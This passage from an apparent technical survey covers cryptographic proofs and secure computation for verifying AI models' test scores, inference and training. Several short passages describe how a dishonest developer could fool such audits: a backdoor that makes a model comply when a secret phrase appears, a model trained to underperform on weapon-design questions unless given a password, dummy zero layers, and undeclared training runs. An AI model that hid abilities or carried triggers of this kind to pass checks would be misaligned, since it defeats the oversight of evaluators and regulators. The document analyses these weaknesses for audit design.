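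If each question fits into 1,024 tokens and the answer is a single letter, FlashProve needs 31 batches of 24 to prove Maverick's answers to 738 questions. At 223 seconds per batch, this would take just under two hours on one H100. The laboratory would receive about 14 gigabytes of proofs and spend about three and a half hours checking them, at 17 seconds per answer. These proofs reveal the individual answers, so keeping the answers hidden would require an additional proof of the score. Based on zkLLMPoT's figures, proving 738 separate runs would take 8 to 12 hours for the smaller models and about 27 hours for the one with 13 billion weights. For South and colleagues' transformer, it would have taken nearly 24 days.

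Proving a test score can remain practical for larger models. Solberg calculates that FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds per active weight per token. At that rate, the proof for the same test would take about 12 GPU hours for a model with 100 billion active weights. A company would do this once per model, whereas it would have to keep proving its daily answers for as long as it offers the service.

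Luck and colleagues suggest stricter settings for a real audit. With 10,000 questions and δ = 0.02, the chance of a wrong verdict in either direction is below 0.1%. If the laboratory tolerates 5% errors, the company passes with an error rate of up to 7% on the test, and the laboratory can then be confident that the true rate is at most 9%. FlashProve would need about 26 GPU hours.

The low error rate is important because a company that fails can make a small change to its model, commit again and ask for another test. If a bad model had a 5% chance of passing each test, a company that tried 20 versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. With a 0.1% chance per test, that would fall to about 2%. The laboratory should also limit the number of attempts and, unless it uses secure computation to hide the questions from the company, draw new ones each time.

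### Rare failures

Measuring accuracy to within 5 points may be good enough for an exam, but a test of that size can miss dangerous behaviour that occurs rarely. A model that complies with one dangerous request in 250 has about a 5% chance of refusing all 738 in a test. If a failure occurs on one request in 100,000, a test with 738 questions has less than a 1% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance of finding it, the laboratory would need about 300,000 questions, and FlashProve would take roughly a month on one GPU to prove the answers.

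Even that assumes users ask questions at random from D. People who want dangerous help will look for wordings that work and share them, so a failure that is rare in the test may be common in use. A dishonest company could also train its model to comply whenever the prompt contains a secret phrase of 20 random letters. A random sample would almost certainly not include the phrase, so the company could still give a valid proof of a perfect score.

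### Proofs that cover a region of inputs

For small networks, a proof can cover every input in a region, including ones that nobody has tried. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, consider a bank that uses a secret network to decide on loans. Each applicant receives the decision together with a number ε and a proof that

f(x) = f(x*) for every x with d(x, x*) ≤ ε.

Here x* is the person's application, and d measures how much two applications differ, ignoring sensitive details such as whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Anyone whose other details are within ε of the applicant's would get the same decision, whatever their sensitive details are.

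The method applies to networks whose only non-linear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into many flat-sided cells and applies one linear formula inside each. The bank starts in the cell that contains x* and works outwards through the nearest walls until it reaches one where the decision changes. It repeats the search for each value of the sensitive details, and the smallest distance it finds is ε. To reduce computation, the proof uses the distance to the infinite plane that contains each wall. This is never more than the distance to the wall itself, so the bank cannot overstate its fairness, though it may understate it.

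On a German credit dataset, each certificate took about 1.17 minutes to generate and was 43.5 kilobytes. The networks had only two hidden layers, with at most eight neurons in each. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the method cannot handle large networks. It also reveals how many walls the search passed through.

PANDA, the system in *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), avoids the search by calculating limits on every number inside the network for all inputs in the region at once. Suppose the number z entering a ReLU lies between −1 and 3. The line 0.75(z + 1) matches the ReLU's values at both ends, 0 and 3, and lies above its graph in between. The line z never rises above the graph. PANDA replaces each ReLU with an upper and a lower line like these and carries the limits through to the output. If the right category still has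 the highest score in the worst case, no input in the region changes the answer.

The owner finds suitable lines outside the proof, where computation takes less work, and proves only that they are valid. For a ReLU, the proof only has to check the upper line at both ends of the interval and confirm that the lower line is one of two permitted lines. For S-shaped functions, it has to check four points: the two ends of the interval and the two points where the curve is parallel to the line.

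PANDA took just under four minutes on one processor core to prove that no small change to a given image alters the result from a network with 2.9 million weights that recognises handwritten digits. Checking the proof took about ten seconds, and the same calculation without a proof takes 0.44 seconds. These timings leave out the masking needed for zero knowledge, which Zhong and colleagues expect to multiply the proving time by a small constant. The limits can be too loose to confirm a true claim, so a network without a certificate is not necessarily fragile. The prototype uses BN254, the curve in the Ethereum Foundation's warning, so a version for real use would need a different commitment.

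*FairZK* (2025) proves fairness for a model as a whole. It derives a limit on unfairness from the weights and summary information about the inputs, without a test set. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million weights. Zhong and colleagues consider such limits weaker than those for a single region.

The company in the running example cannot use these methods for its language model. PANDA works on simple layered networks, and its running time grows with the cube of the layers' width, so layers 16 times as wide take about 4,096 times as long. It is also unclear which prompts should count as close to each other, since adding "not" to a request changes a single token but reverses the meaning.

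### Turning "safe" into a formula

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that a valid proof certifies the relation its designers encoded. Someone must therefore write a property as a computation before the company can prove it. This is easy for accuracy on a multiple-choice test, but there is no agreed formula for "safe" or "honest". A formula for honesty would have to compare what the model writes with what it internally represents as true, and researchers have no accepted way to read those representations from the weights.

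Even refusal of dangerous requests is difficult to score. A rule that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" gives full marks to a model that writes the phrase and then helps anyway. The laboratory could use a second language model as a judge, but the company would then have to prove the judge's calculations too, and the judge makes mistakes. In zkLLMPoT, the company also knows the scoring rule before it commits to its model, so if the judge's weights are public, it can train the model to produce answers that the judge scores highly.

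A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score for refusals. The laboratory can address this by also testing harmless requests. A set of different tests is generally harder to satisfy by accident or trickery than a single test. But people still have to decide which tests together amount to safety, and they can disagree about that even if they accept every proof. South and colleagues write that a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a general guarantee of safety.

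### Linking the certificate to the service

Proofs of inference that refer to the same commitment c show that the certificate applies to the model that answers customers. Luck and colleagues suggest that the laboratory sign the commitment once the model has passed the test. A customer who trusts the laboratory can then check answers against c without downloading the test.

To save money, South and colleagues propose that the company prove only the answers that customers challenge. If it used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, 29 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of catching it. The company must not know in advance which answers customers will challenge. South and colleagues suggest that whichever side loses a challenge could pay for the proof.

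A model with the right weights can still behave differently after deployment. Suppose the laboratory tested the model without a system prompt, and the company later adds an instruction never to turn down a paying customer. The weights still match the commitment, but the model may stop refusing requests that it refused during testing. The certificate therefore has to include the system prompt and the settings for choosing tokens, and the proofs of inference must show that the company used them.

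### Capability and computing work

A proof for an architecture with 400 billion weights shows customers only that the weights fit that architecture, and the model may effectively be much smaller. Zhong and colleagues mention that an owner can add dummy layers to a network to hide its true size, and a company could use the same trick to exaggerate it. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to its input, so a layer whose final matrices contain only zeros changes nothing. A company could declare 100 layers, fill 80 of them with zeros and still prove every answer correctly. Its servers could skip the empty layers, so the declared architecture also does not show how much computation went into an answer. A rule against zeros would not help much, because the company could choose other weights that cancel out.

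A high score on new, difficult questions is good evidence of what a model can do, since a weak model would be very unlikely to get one. A low score is harder to interpret. Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that a model cannot help design a weapon. The company could train the model to answer questions about weapon design badly unless the prompt contains a password, then commit to those weights and prove the low score. Evaluators who have the weights can look for hidden abilities by training the model further on the task, but a proof about the committed model's answers does not cover what it could do after such training.

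## Proving how a model was trained

A test score shows how the company's model behaves, but not where its weights came from. A publisher may want to know whether the company trained on its novels, and a regulator may want to know how much computation the training used. They can rarely tell from the finished weights. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, point out that statistical tests cannot reliably determine whether a large model trained on a particular text.

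A proof of training shows that the company produced its weights by running a stated procedure on a committed dataset. A second proof can then show the publisher that this dataset contains none of the novels. The publisher needs the first proof as well, because without it the company could commit to a collection of licensed books that it never used. zkLLMPoT from Liang and colleagues could not help the publisher, because it proves only the finished model's score.

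### One step of gradient descent

Sun and colleagues write out the equations of a training step for a simple network with ReLU between its layers. Let A₀ be the batch of examples, with one example in each row, Y the correct answers and Wₖ the weights of layer k. The forward pass computes

Zₖ = Aₖ₋₁Wₖ and Aₖ = ReLU(Zₖ)

for each layer in turn, without ReLU after the last. The backward pass starts from the error in the output, G = Z − Y, and moves back through the layers:

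Gₖ₋₁ = (GₖWₖᵀ) ⊙ ReLU′(Zₖ₋₁).

Here ᵀ swaps rows and columns, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ReLU′ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The update is

Wₖ ← Wₖ − η · Aₖ₋₁ᵀGₖ.

For example, a model might have two layers with one weight each, 3 and 1. The first layer turns an input of 2 into 6, and the second leaves it at 6. If the correct answer is 4, the error is 2. The gradient of the second weight is 6 × 2 = 12. Passing the error back through that weight gives 2 × 1 = 2, so the gradient of the first weight is 2 × 2 = 4. With η = 0.01, the weights become 2.96 and 0.88, and the output for the same input falls to about 5.2.

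For each training step, the company has to prove the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. Sumcheck handles the matrix products in all three, but a step needs about three times as many multiplications as a forward pass alone. Many training methods also keep running averages of past gradients, and the proof has to carry these from step to step along with the weights. Allen and colleagues consider training substantially harder to prove than inference, partly because a run is long and each step depends on the one before.

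The choice of batches also needs a proof. A company that picked its own batches could leave out most of the committed data, or order the examples to plant hidden behaviour in the model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by using public random numbers to set the order after the company has committed to the data.

Training also requires finer arithmetic than inference, because each update changes a weight only slightly. If the smallest unit is 0.001, an update of 0.0007 disappears when the system rounds down, but becomes 0.001 when it rounds to the nearest unit. To prove that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, the prover supplies a remainder r and shows that

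2a + c = 2c · b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For a = 7 and c = 10, the equation holds with b = 1 and r = 4. Rounding down instead lowered accuracy by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points in Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' tests on three image classifiers.

### From logistic regression to neural networks

In 2023, Garg and colleagues formulated the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training and tested it on logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. This model has only one layer, so training it doesn't require passing errors back through earlier layers. Peng and colleagues explain that the size of the proof depends on the number of training examples, not on the number of features in each. The prover reads the data from storage as it goes, so it doesn't have to hold the whole computation in memory.

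Sun and colleagues' zkDL extended such proofs to neural networks with millions of weights. For each number z that enters a ReLU, the company commits to its absolute value and to a bit that is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. For z = −3, these are 3 and 0. Multiplying the absolute value by the bit gives the ReLU's output, and multiplying the incoming gradient by the same bit gives the gradient that the ReLU passes back. These commitments also fix the values between layers, so the company can stack the equations of all the layers, and of many training steps, and prove them together instead of working backwards one layer at a time.

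Proving each layer separately, zkDL took 49 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove one training step for a network with about 10 million weights and a batch of 64 images. Proving the layers together reduced this to 6.2 seconds, and combining 16 or more steps reduced it to about 0.85 seconds per step. With 1,024 steps combined, checking the proof took 0.19 seconds per step. At these rates, a run of a million steps would take about ten days to prove and more than two days to check.

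Kaizen, a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, uses recursive proofs to keep the verifier's work small. Each new proof covers one more training step and also shows that the previous proof was valid, so the verifier needs to check only the last one. But proving one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier, takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

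By a rough calculation, zkDL would take about 17,000 years on 16,384 A100s to prove the training of one of the largest models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. zkDL takes 0.86 seconds to prove a step of about 3.8 billion arithmetic operations, if each weight needs two operations per example in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 16,384 H100s. The estimate assumes that proving time grows in proportion to the arithmetic, that a transformer's other functions add no proving time, and that the work divides perfectly among the A100s.

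Newer proof systems are much faster. If someone extended FlashProve to training, and it took three times as long per active weight and token as it does now, the same proof would take about 20 years on 16,384 GPUs. This estimate is probably too low, since training needs more precise arithmetic.

### Proving that training protected privacy

A company may want to prove only one property of its training method. Suppose it trains on medical records and promises that no single patient's record has much influence on the model. Differentially private training limits this influence by shrinking large gradients and adding noise:

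g = (1/B) · (Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise),

where gᵢ is the gradient from record i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, B is the size of the batch and C is the limit. If C is 1, a record whose gradient has length 5 counts for a fifth of what it otherwise would.

The finished weights don't show whether the company added the noise. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* explains that the proof therefore has to show that the company shrank the gradients and added the declared amount of noise at every step. A company that chose the noise itself might pick values close to zero, and a verifier that knew the noise could subtract it. One solution is for the company to commit to a random string, receive another from the verifier, and derive the noise from both. Confidential-DPproof, a system from 2024, took on the order of 100 hours to train a model with such a guarantee on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

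### Proofs of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, for example to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. A popular method called LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, the company trains only 65,536. The proof still has to cover the forward and backward passes through the frozen layers, but not gradients or updates for their weights.

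VeriLoRA, published in 2026, takes about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one LoRA step for a model with 13 billion weights. Peng and colleagues report that checking the proof takes less than 4 seconds. At 250 seconds per step, proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take about 29 days on one GPU.

Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step for texts of 2,048 tokens, or about two to four days for 10,000 steps. Their system combines the proofs of all the steps into a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. It commits to a manifest that lists the data's sources and licences and sets a quota for each source. If a hospital allows its records to make up at most 5% of the training examples, a company that exceeds this share cannot produce a valid proof.

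A proof of fine-tuning starts from a given base model and does not cover how that model was trained. The company in the running example could prove that it used only licensed text to teach its model to refuse, but the publisher still would not know whether the novels were in the base model's training data.

### Answering questions about the data with ZkAudit

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, ZkAudit, combines a proof of training with later queries. The company first commits to each training example separately and publishes the commitments in sorted order. Starting from random weights or a public model, it then trains on the examples in an order set by the public random numbers and proves each step. Finally, it publishes a commitment to the trained weights.

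Anyone can then propose a function F of the data and the weights. The company computes F privately and publishes the result, with a proof that it used the same data and weights as in training. The system can handle any computable function, including one that outputs the training data, so the company has to read each proposed function and refuse those that would reveal too much.

The publisher would be asking for a copyright audit. The company converts each training example into a list of numbers that describes its content, and proves that none of these lists is too similar to the one for the protected work. In a test on 1,020 photographs of flowers, the audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. At the same price, auditing a billion images would cost roughly $100 million. The result depends on how similarity is measured. An exact comparison misses a copy of a novel with one altered word,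 while a loose one may flag books that only share a genre.

ZkAudit can also test whether a platform hides certain posts or products. The auditor compares an item's actual position with the position implied by the recommendation model's scores. The company can estimate the implied position from a random sample of other items. On a set of film ratings, a sample of 600 estimated the position to within 5 percentage points and cost $0.42, while a sample of 14,979 estimated it to within 1 point and cost $10.59. A counterfactual audit, which tests how different training inputs would change the recommendations, cost $8,456 because the company has to train the model twice and prove both runs.

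For MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, proving a training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained their small models in full but only estimated the total cost of proving the training. They put it at $282 for the cheapest setting that kept accuracy within one percentage point of ordinary training. At the highest precision, the models lost at most 0.7 points of accuracy.

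ZkAudit hides the weights and the data but reveals the model's architecture. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a similar problem with proofs of training in general, which include the training procedure in the public statement even though companies often treat it as a trade secret. ZkAudit also doesn't protect against poisoned data. If an attacker slips harmful examples into the dataset before the company commits to it, an honest company will train on them and produce a valid proof.

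### Checking random steps

Proving only some of the training steps takes much less computation. In VeriML (2021) and the later zkMLaaS, the company commits to the intermediate weights throughout training, then proves steps that the verifier picks at random. As with the random checks in FlashProve-Next, the chance of catching false steps depends on how common they are. When 1% of the steps are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if only one step in 100,000 is false, even 1,000 checks have just a 1% chance of finding it. Missing a few false steps matters because Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that attackers can poison a language model with a nearly constant number of examples, however large its training set.

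Earlier methods did not use cryptographic proofs. In proof-of-learning, from 2021, the company saves its weights at intervals so that a verifier can repeat parts of the training. The guarantee is only probabilistic and does not cover a cheater willing to spend as much computation as honest training would take. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a protocol that relies on models' tendency to briefly memorise the examples they have just been trained on. If the company trained on the declared data in the declared order, each saved set of weights should fit the most recent examples unusually well.

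Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that this test often misses extra data, because a company that trains on both the declared books and the publisher's novels still produces weights that fit the declared books. Their own system records a fingerprint of the weights at every update by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the result. A false update that leaves the fingerprint unchanged has to alter many weights at once, so replaying that step clearly reveals it. Replaying 1% of the steps increased training time by at most 19% for a model with 2 billion weights.

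The replays run on the company's own machines, controlled by a program whose code Liu and Sharma have deliberately scrambled. Liu and Sharma assume that the company cannot forge the program's behaviour or change its code undetected. This assumption may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of academic models, one of the system's intended uses. But a large AI company with skilled engineers and a strong reason to cheat might well find a way to tamper with the program.

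### A 2026 design for frontier pre-training

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) considers how governments could verify each other's compliance with limits on AI. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker's team estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre's team proposed a design for verifying pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, which they estimate would add only 2 to 10% to a company's training costs.

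Before training begins, the company publishes

h = H(H(spec) ‖ R(data) ‖ R(w₀)),

where ‖ joins strings, spec is a private description of the model and the training procedure, and w₀ is the initial weights. R stands for the top of a tree of hashes, which lets the company later reveal or prove single entries. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the company trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the description.

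During training, the company hashes six tables of intermediate values in every layer at every step and publishes the hashes in a chain. The auditor also installs devices that tap the cables between the company's machines and hash the traffic. Without these taps, all the evidence would come from the company, which could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.

At the start, the auditor commits to a secret random seed that determines which steps to check, and reveals it only once the chain is complete. For each of these steps, the company reloads the weights, repeats the step and proves that randomly selected results follow from the committed values. If 1% of a table's entries are wrong, a check of 4,605 random entries has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing all the errors. The proof covers the GPU's actual floating-point operations, so the company doesn't need to train an integer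 model. But the training has to be deterministic, giving identical results every time, or an honest company could not reproduce the values it hashed.

The company also has to store enough to repeat the selected steps. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so storing a copy for each of 100 steps takes about 81 terabytes. To allow checks on the entire run, the company must keep far more or be able to recompute old steps exactly from occasional backups.

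The table shows the basis for the estimated costs, for a model of that size and a training budget of 100 million dollars.

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for an optimised program |
| Storing weights | under 0.1% | Estimated |
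| Proofs for selected checks | about 0.33% | Estimated from an assumed proving speed |
| Total | about 2–10% | Estimated |

The 2 to 10% figure is much lower than Baker and colleagues' mainly because the company proves so little of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof for one full step would take about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget, and would still check only a sample of the entries in each step. The budget in the table pays for ten full-step proofs and about 10,600 smaller checks.

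A stricter audit of 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million. If 1% of a run's steps were false, the audit would fail to catch any of them only about once in 23,000 audits, but it would miss a single false step 99% of the time.

The design works better for enforcing a limit on computation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations and relies on companies to report their own totals. Secretly training for extra steps would produce extra network traffic, which the taps would count. A company that trained on twice the declared data would use undeclared examples in half of its steps, so seven random checks would have a 99% chance of catching it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

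Nobody has built the full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. They consider the backward pass the greatest risk, because nobody has proved one for a complete language model in native floating-point arithmetic. An auditor would also have to distinguish deliberate changes from the random errors that GPUs occasionally make, perhaps hundreds in a run of this size.

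The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, so it could not verify the training of Llama 4 Maverick. It also does not cover training spread over several data centres, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers. The company would then also have to prove that the model wrote those answers. The taps cannot capture traffic between GPUs inside the same machine. When several of these GPUs share a single matrix product, the available methods for making their communication deterministic reduce its speed by 64 to 89%. The estimate of 2 to 10% does not include this slowdown.

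### Undeclared runs and false data

A proof of training shows that a particular run took place, but it cannot rule out other runs by the company. The company could train one model on licensed books and prove every step, while training another on the publisher's novels elsewhere. The first run's commitments contain no information about the second run, so no improvement to the proof could reveal it.

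A customer who receives a proof of inference with every answer doesn't need to know about secret training runs, because the proofs show that the answers come from the declared model. But a government that has agreed with a rival to limit the size of training runs needs to know that the rival has no secret runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats checking for secret runs as a separate task, which inspectors could help with by checking that AI chips have not gone to undeclared data centres.

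A secret run can also affect a declared one. If the company secretly trains a model on the novels and then presents its weights as the starting point, a valid proof of the declared training won't show where most of the model's knowledge came from. The verifier should require that the initial weights come from a public random seed or from a model whose training has its own proof. The company could also have the secret model write new text and add it to the declared dataset. An audit that searched the dataset for the novels might find nothing, even though the declared model had learned from them indirectly.

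The commitment to the data has a similar limit. It prevents the company from changing the dataset later, but it doesn't show that the company described the data truthfully. The company could label a pirated novel as licensed, or invent the medical records it claims to have collected. If publishers signed the files they license, the company could prove that every book in the dataset carries a valid signature. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest adding proofs that the data came from a particular database and that the company prepared it correctly for training, but someone must still vouch for what the database contains.

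## Computing jointly on a hidden model and hidden inputs

The proofs described so far hide the company's weights but not the laboratory's questions. Commit-then-challenge keeps the questions secret only until the test, after which the company can train its next model on them. The laboratory then has to write a new test, which is expensive. Some questions are also dangerous to reveal, because precise questions about biological weapons may help someone build them.

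Leaks are common and can be accidental. Xu and colleagues (2024), cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 language models. A company that sincerely promises not to store the test questions may still accidentally include them in a later training run.

*TRUCE* (2024) sorts arrangements by who trusts whom. If the laboratory trusts the company, it can send the company its questions, and if the company trusts the laboratory, it can send the laboratory its weights. If both trust a third party, they can send it the questions and the weights, and it can run the test. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) and homomorphic encryption are for cases where no such trust exists.

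### Secret sharing

Many MPC protocols begin by splitting every secret number into random shares that add up to it. Suppose the laboratory's question contains the number x = 6, the company's model contains the weight y = 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 97. The laboratory picks 50 at random, keeps it and sends the company 53, because 50 + 53 = 103, which is 6 modulo 97. The company learns nothing about x from 53, since every value of x is equally likely to produce it. The company likewise splits 7 into 74, which it keeps, and 30, which it sends to the laboratory.

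The two parties can add x and y without exchanging messages. The laboratory adds its shares to get 80, and the company adds its own to get 127, or 30 modulo 97. These results add up to 110, or 13 modulo 97, which is the sum of 6 and 7. The parties can also multiply a shared number by a public constant without communicating, because each multiplies its own share by the constant.

Multiplying x by y is harder because the product (50 + 53)(30 + 74) contains the terms 50 × 74 and 53 × 30, and each combines a number only the laboratory knows with one only the company knows. In 1991 Donald Beaver solved this with triples that the parties prepare in advance. Each triple consists of random shared numbers a, b and c with c = ab. In this example, a = 10, b = 20 and c = 200, which is 6 modulo 97.

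| Number | Laboratory's share | Company's share |
|---|---|---|
| x = 6 | 50 | 53 |
| y = 7 | 30 | 74 |
| a = 10 | 40 | 67 |
| b = 20 | 90 | 27 |
| c = 200 | 15 | 88 |

Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x and sends the other the result. The laboratory sends 10 and the company sends −14, so both learn that x − a = −4. They do the same with y and b, sending −60 and 47, and learn that y − b = −13. Since x is a − 4 and y is b − 13,

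xy = c − 4b − 13a + (−4)(−13) = 200 − 80 − 130 + 52 = 42.

Neither party knows a, b or c, but each can apply the formula to its own shares, and one of them adds the 52. The laboratory gets 15 − 360 − 520 + 52 = −813, which is 60 modulo 97. The company gets 88 − 108 − 871 = −891, which is 79. These are shares of the product, because 60 + 79 = 139, or 42 modulo 97. The parties can use them in the next step, and they combine their shares of the final result only at the end.

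The −4 and −13 reveal nothing about x and y because a and b are random. However, each triple is safe for only one multiplication. If the parties used the same a to hide two numbers, anyone could subtract one opened value from the other and learn the difference between the two hidden numbers.

Triples also exist for whole matrices. To multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices this way, each party sends about 34 million numbers in a single exchange. If it handled each of the 69 billion products separately, it would send about 137 billion. The triples don't depend on the questions or the weights, so the parties can generate them in advance with a slower protocol or get them from a dealer, a third party that hands out random numbers and then takes no further part. A dealer that colluded with one party could reveal the other's secret, either the laboratory's questions or the company's weights.

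### Why softmax and activations dominate the cost

On an ordinary computer, most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that with cryptography, most of the work is instead in softmax, activation functions and normalisation, which take many exchanges of messages, while a matrix product takes one.

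Computing an activation function such as ReLU requires checking whether a number is negative. The number −3, stored as 94, might have the shares 50 and 44, and neither share reveals the sign. To find the sign, the parties can split the shares into bits and add them under secret sharing, where each carry depends on the bits below it. This takes many small multiplications, and some can't start until others finish.

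Softmax needs the largest score in each row, an exponential for every score and a division. Finding the largest of 1,024 scores in a knockout tournament takes ten rounds of comparisons, and each comparison may take several exchanges of messages. The rounding after each multiplication usually takes further exchanges.

The delay between the parties therefore matters as well as the amount of data. A thousand consecutive exchanges take 0.05 seconds on a local network with a delay of 0.05 milliseconds, but a minute over the internet with a delay of 60 milliseconds.

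Many systems reduce this overhead by replacing the difficult functions with simpler ones. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, seven compute the original model exactly, 40 approximate it, and 14 change its design. As with integer models, the laboratory's result then applies only if customers also get the changed version.

### Garbled circuits and function secret sharing

Garbled circuits, which come from Andrew Yao's work in the 1980s, avoid most of the exchanges. The parties write the calculation as a circuit of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. The company picks two random labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each possible pair of input labels and sends the laboratory the encrypted table. The laboratory holds one label per wire, so it can decrypt only one entry in each table, and it does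 not know which bit the resulting label represents. It gets the labels for its own question through oblivious transfer, a protocol that lets it receive one of two labels without the company learning which.

Garbled circuits need only a few exchanges, however deep the circuit is, but the company must send new tables for every calculation. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes about a thousand gates, so the method suits comparisons better than large matrix products.

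Function secret sharing also reduces the number of exchanges. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes how it works for a hidden number x inside a model. A dealer picks a random mask r and gives each party a share of it, along with a key for the function the parties want to compute, such as whether x is negative. The parties reveal x + r to each other, but they can learn nothing about x from this sum. Each party then applies its key to x + r on its own machine and gets a share of the answer. A comparison takes one exchange, but each key works only once, so a language model needs a great many keys.

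SIGMA, a 2024 GPU system that researchers still use as a baseline, combines function secret sharing for such functions with secret sharing for the matrix products. FuseFSS handles many functions with the same two kinds of key. Ma and colleagues found that FuseFSS ran 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA, with keys 20 to 24% smaller, on GPT-style models and on BERT, a 2018 model that analyses text.

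### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the laboratory creates a secret key, encrypts its questions and sends them to the company. The company runs its model on the encrypted questions and returns encrypted answers, which only the laboratory can decrypt. The weights never leave the company's machines, and the two sides don't need to exchange messages during the calculation.

A toy scheme for single bits shows how someone can compute on data they cannot read. The laboratory's secret key is 101. To encrypt a bit m, it computes

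m + 2e + 101k,

where e is a small random number, called the noise, and k is a large one. To decrypt, it divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd, which means 1, or even, which means 0. With e = 3 and k = 5, the bit 1 becomes 7 + 505 = 512. With e = 4 and k = 8, it becomes 9 + 808 = 817. The company can multiply these without the key to get 418,304. The remainder is 7 × 9 = 63, which is odd, so the laboratory correctly decrypts the product as 1.

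Each multiplication also multiplies the noise. Suppose the company multiplies the result by a third encryption of 1, such as 308, which leaves the remainder 5. The remainder should now be 7 × 9 × 5 = 315, but a remainder cannot exceed 100, so the laboratory gets 12 instead. Because 12 is even, the laboratory wrongly decrypts the product as 0.

Recent systems for language models mostly use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of approximate numbers into one encrypted message, or ciphertext. After each multiplication, the company rescales the ciphertext to keep the numbers and their noise at a manageable size. Rescaling uses up part of the modulus, the large number analogous to 101 in the toy scheme. *TurboFHE* (2026) explains that the number of further multiplications a ciphertext can support is roughly proportional to the number of prime factors left in its modulus.

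When the modulus is nearly used up, the company has to refresh the ciphertext, a step called bootstrapping. It essentially runs the decryption formula on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the laboratory's key, so it never sees the contents. The refresh requires many multiplications. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for Llama-3-8B, sets aside 15 consecutive multiplications for each refresh and has 13 left for the model. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) points out that refreshing introduces a further approximation error.

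A single refresh no longer takes long. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) reports refreshing a ciphertext with 16,384 numbers in 4.82 milliseconds on a workstation GPU. But a language model needs many refreshes, because the company must build exponentials, divisions and square roots out of long chains of additions and multiplications.

*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system that generates text entirely under encryption, including the choice of each token. With GPT-2 Small on H100 GPUs, placing the refreshes carefully cut their number from 11,751 to 1,072 per generated token, and the time per token from 4,715 seconds to 544. Processing the prompt took another 4,630 seconds, so a 20-token answer would take more than four hours. The system's approximations also sometimes changed which token the model chose.

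### Measured costs for transformers

The table shows results that Das and colleagues collected for models with 7 to 13 billion weights, and their projections for a model with 70 billion. All four systems protect against semi-honest adversaries, which follow the protocol but try to learn secrets from the messages they receive.

| System | Method and participants | Conditions | Time per token | Data sent per token | Projected time at 70 billion weights |
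|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (2024) | Function secret sharing, two parties and a dealer | GPUs, 9.4 Gbps network, keys already delivered | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB | about 2 minutes |
| PUMA (2023) | Secret sharing, three parties | 20 Gbps network | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | about 27 minutes |
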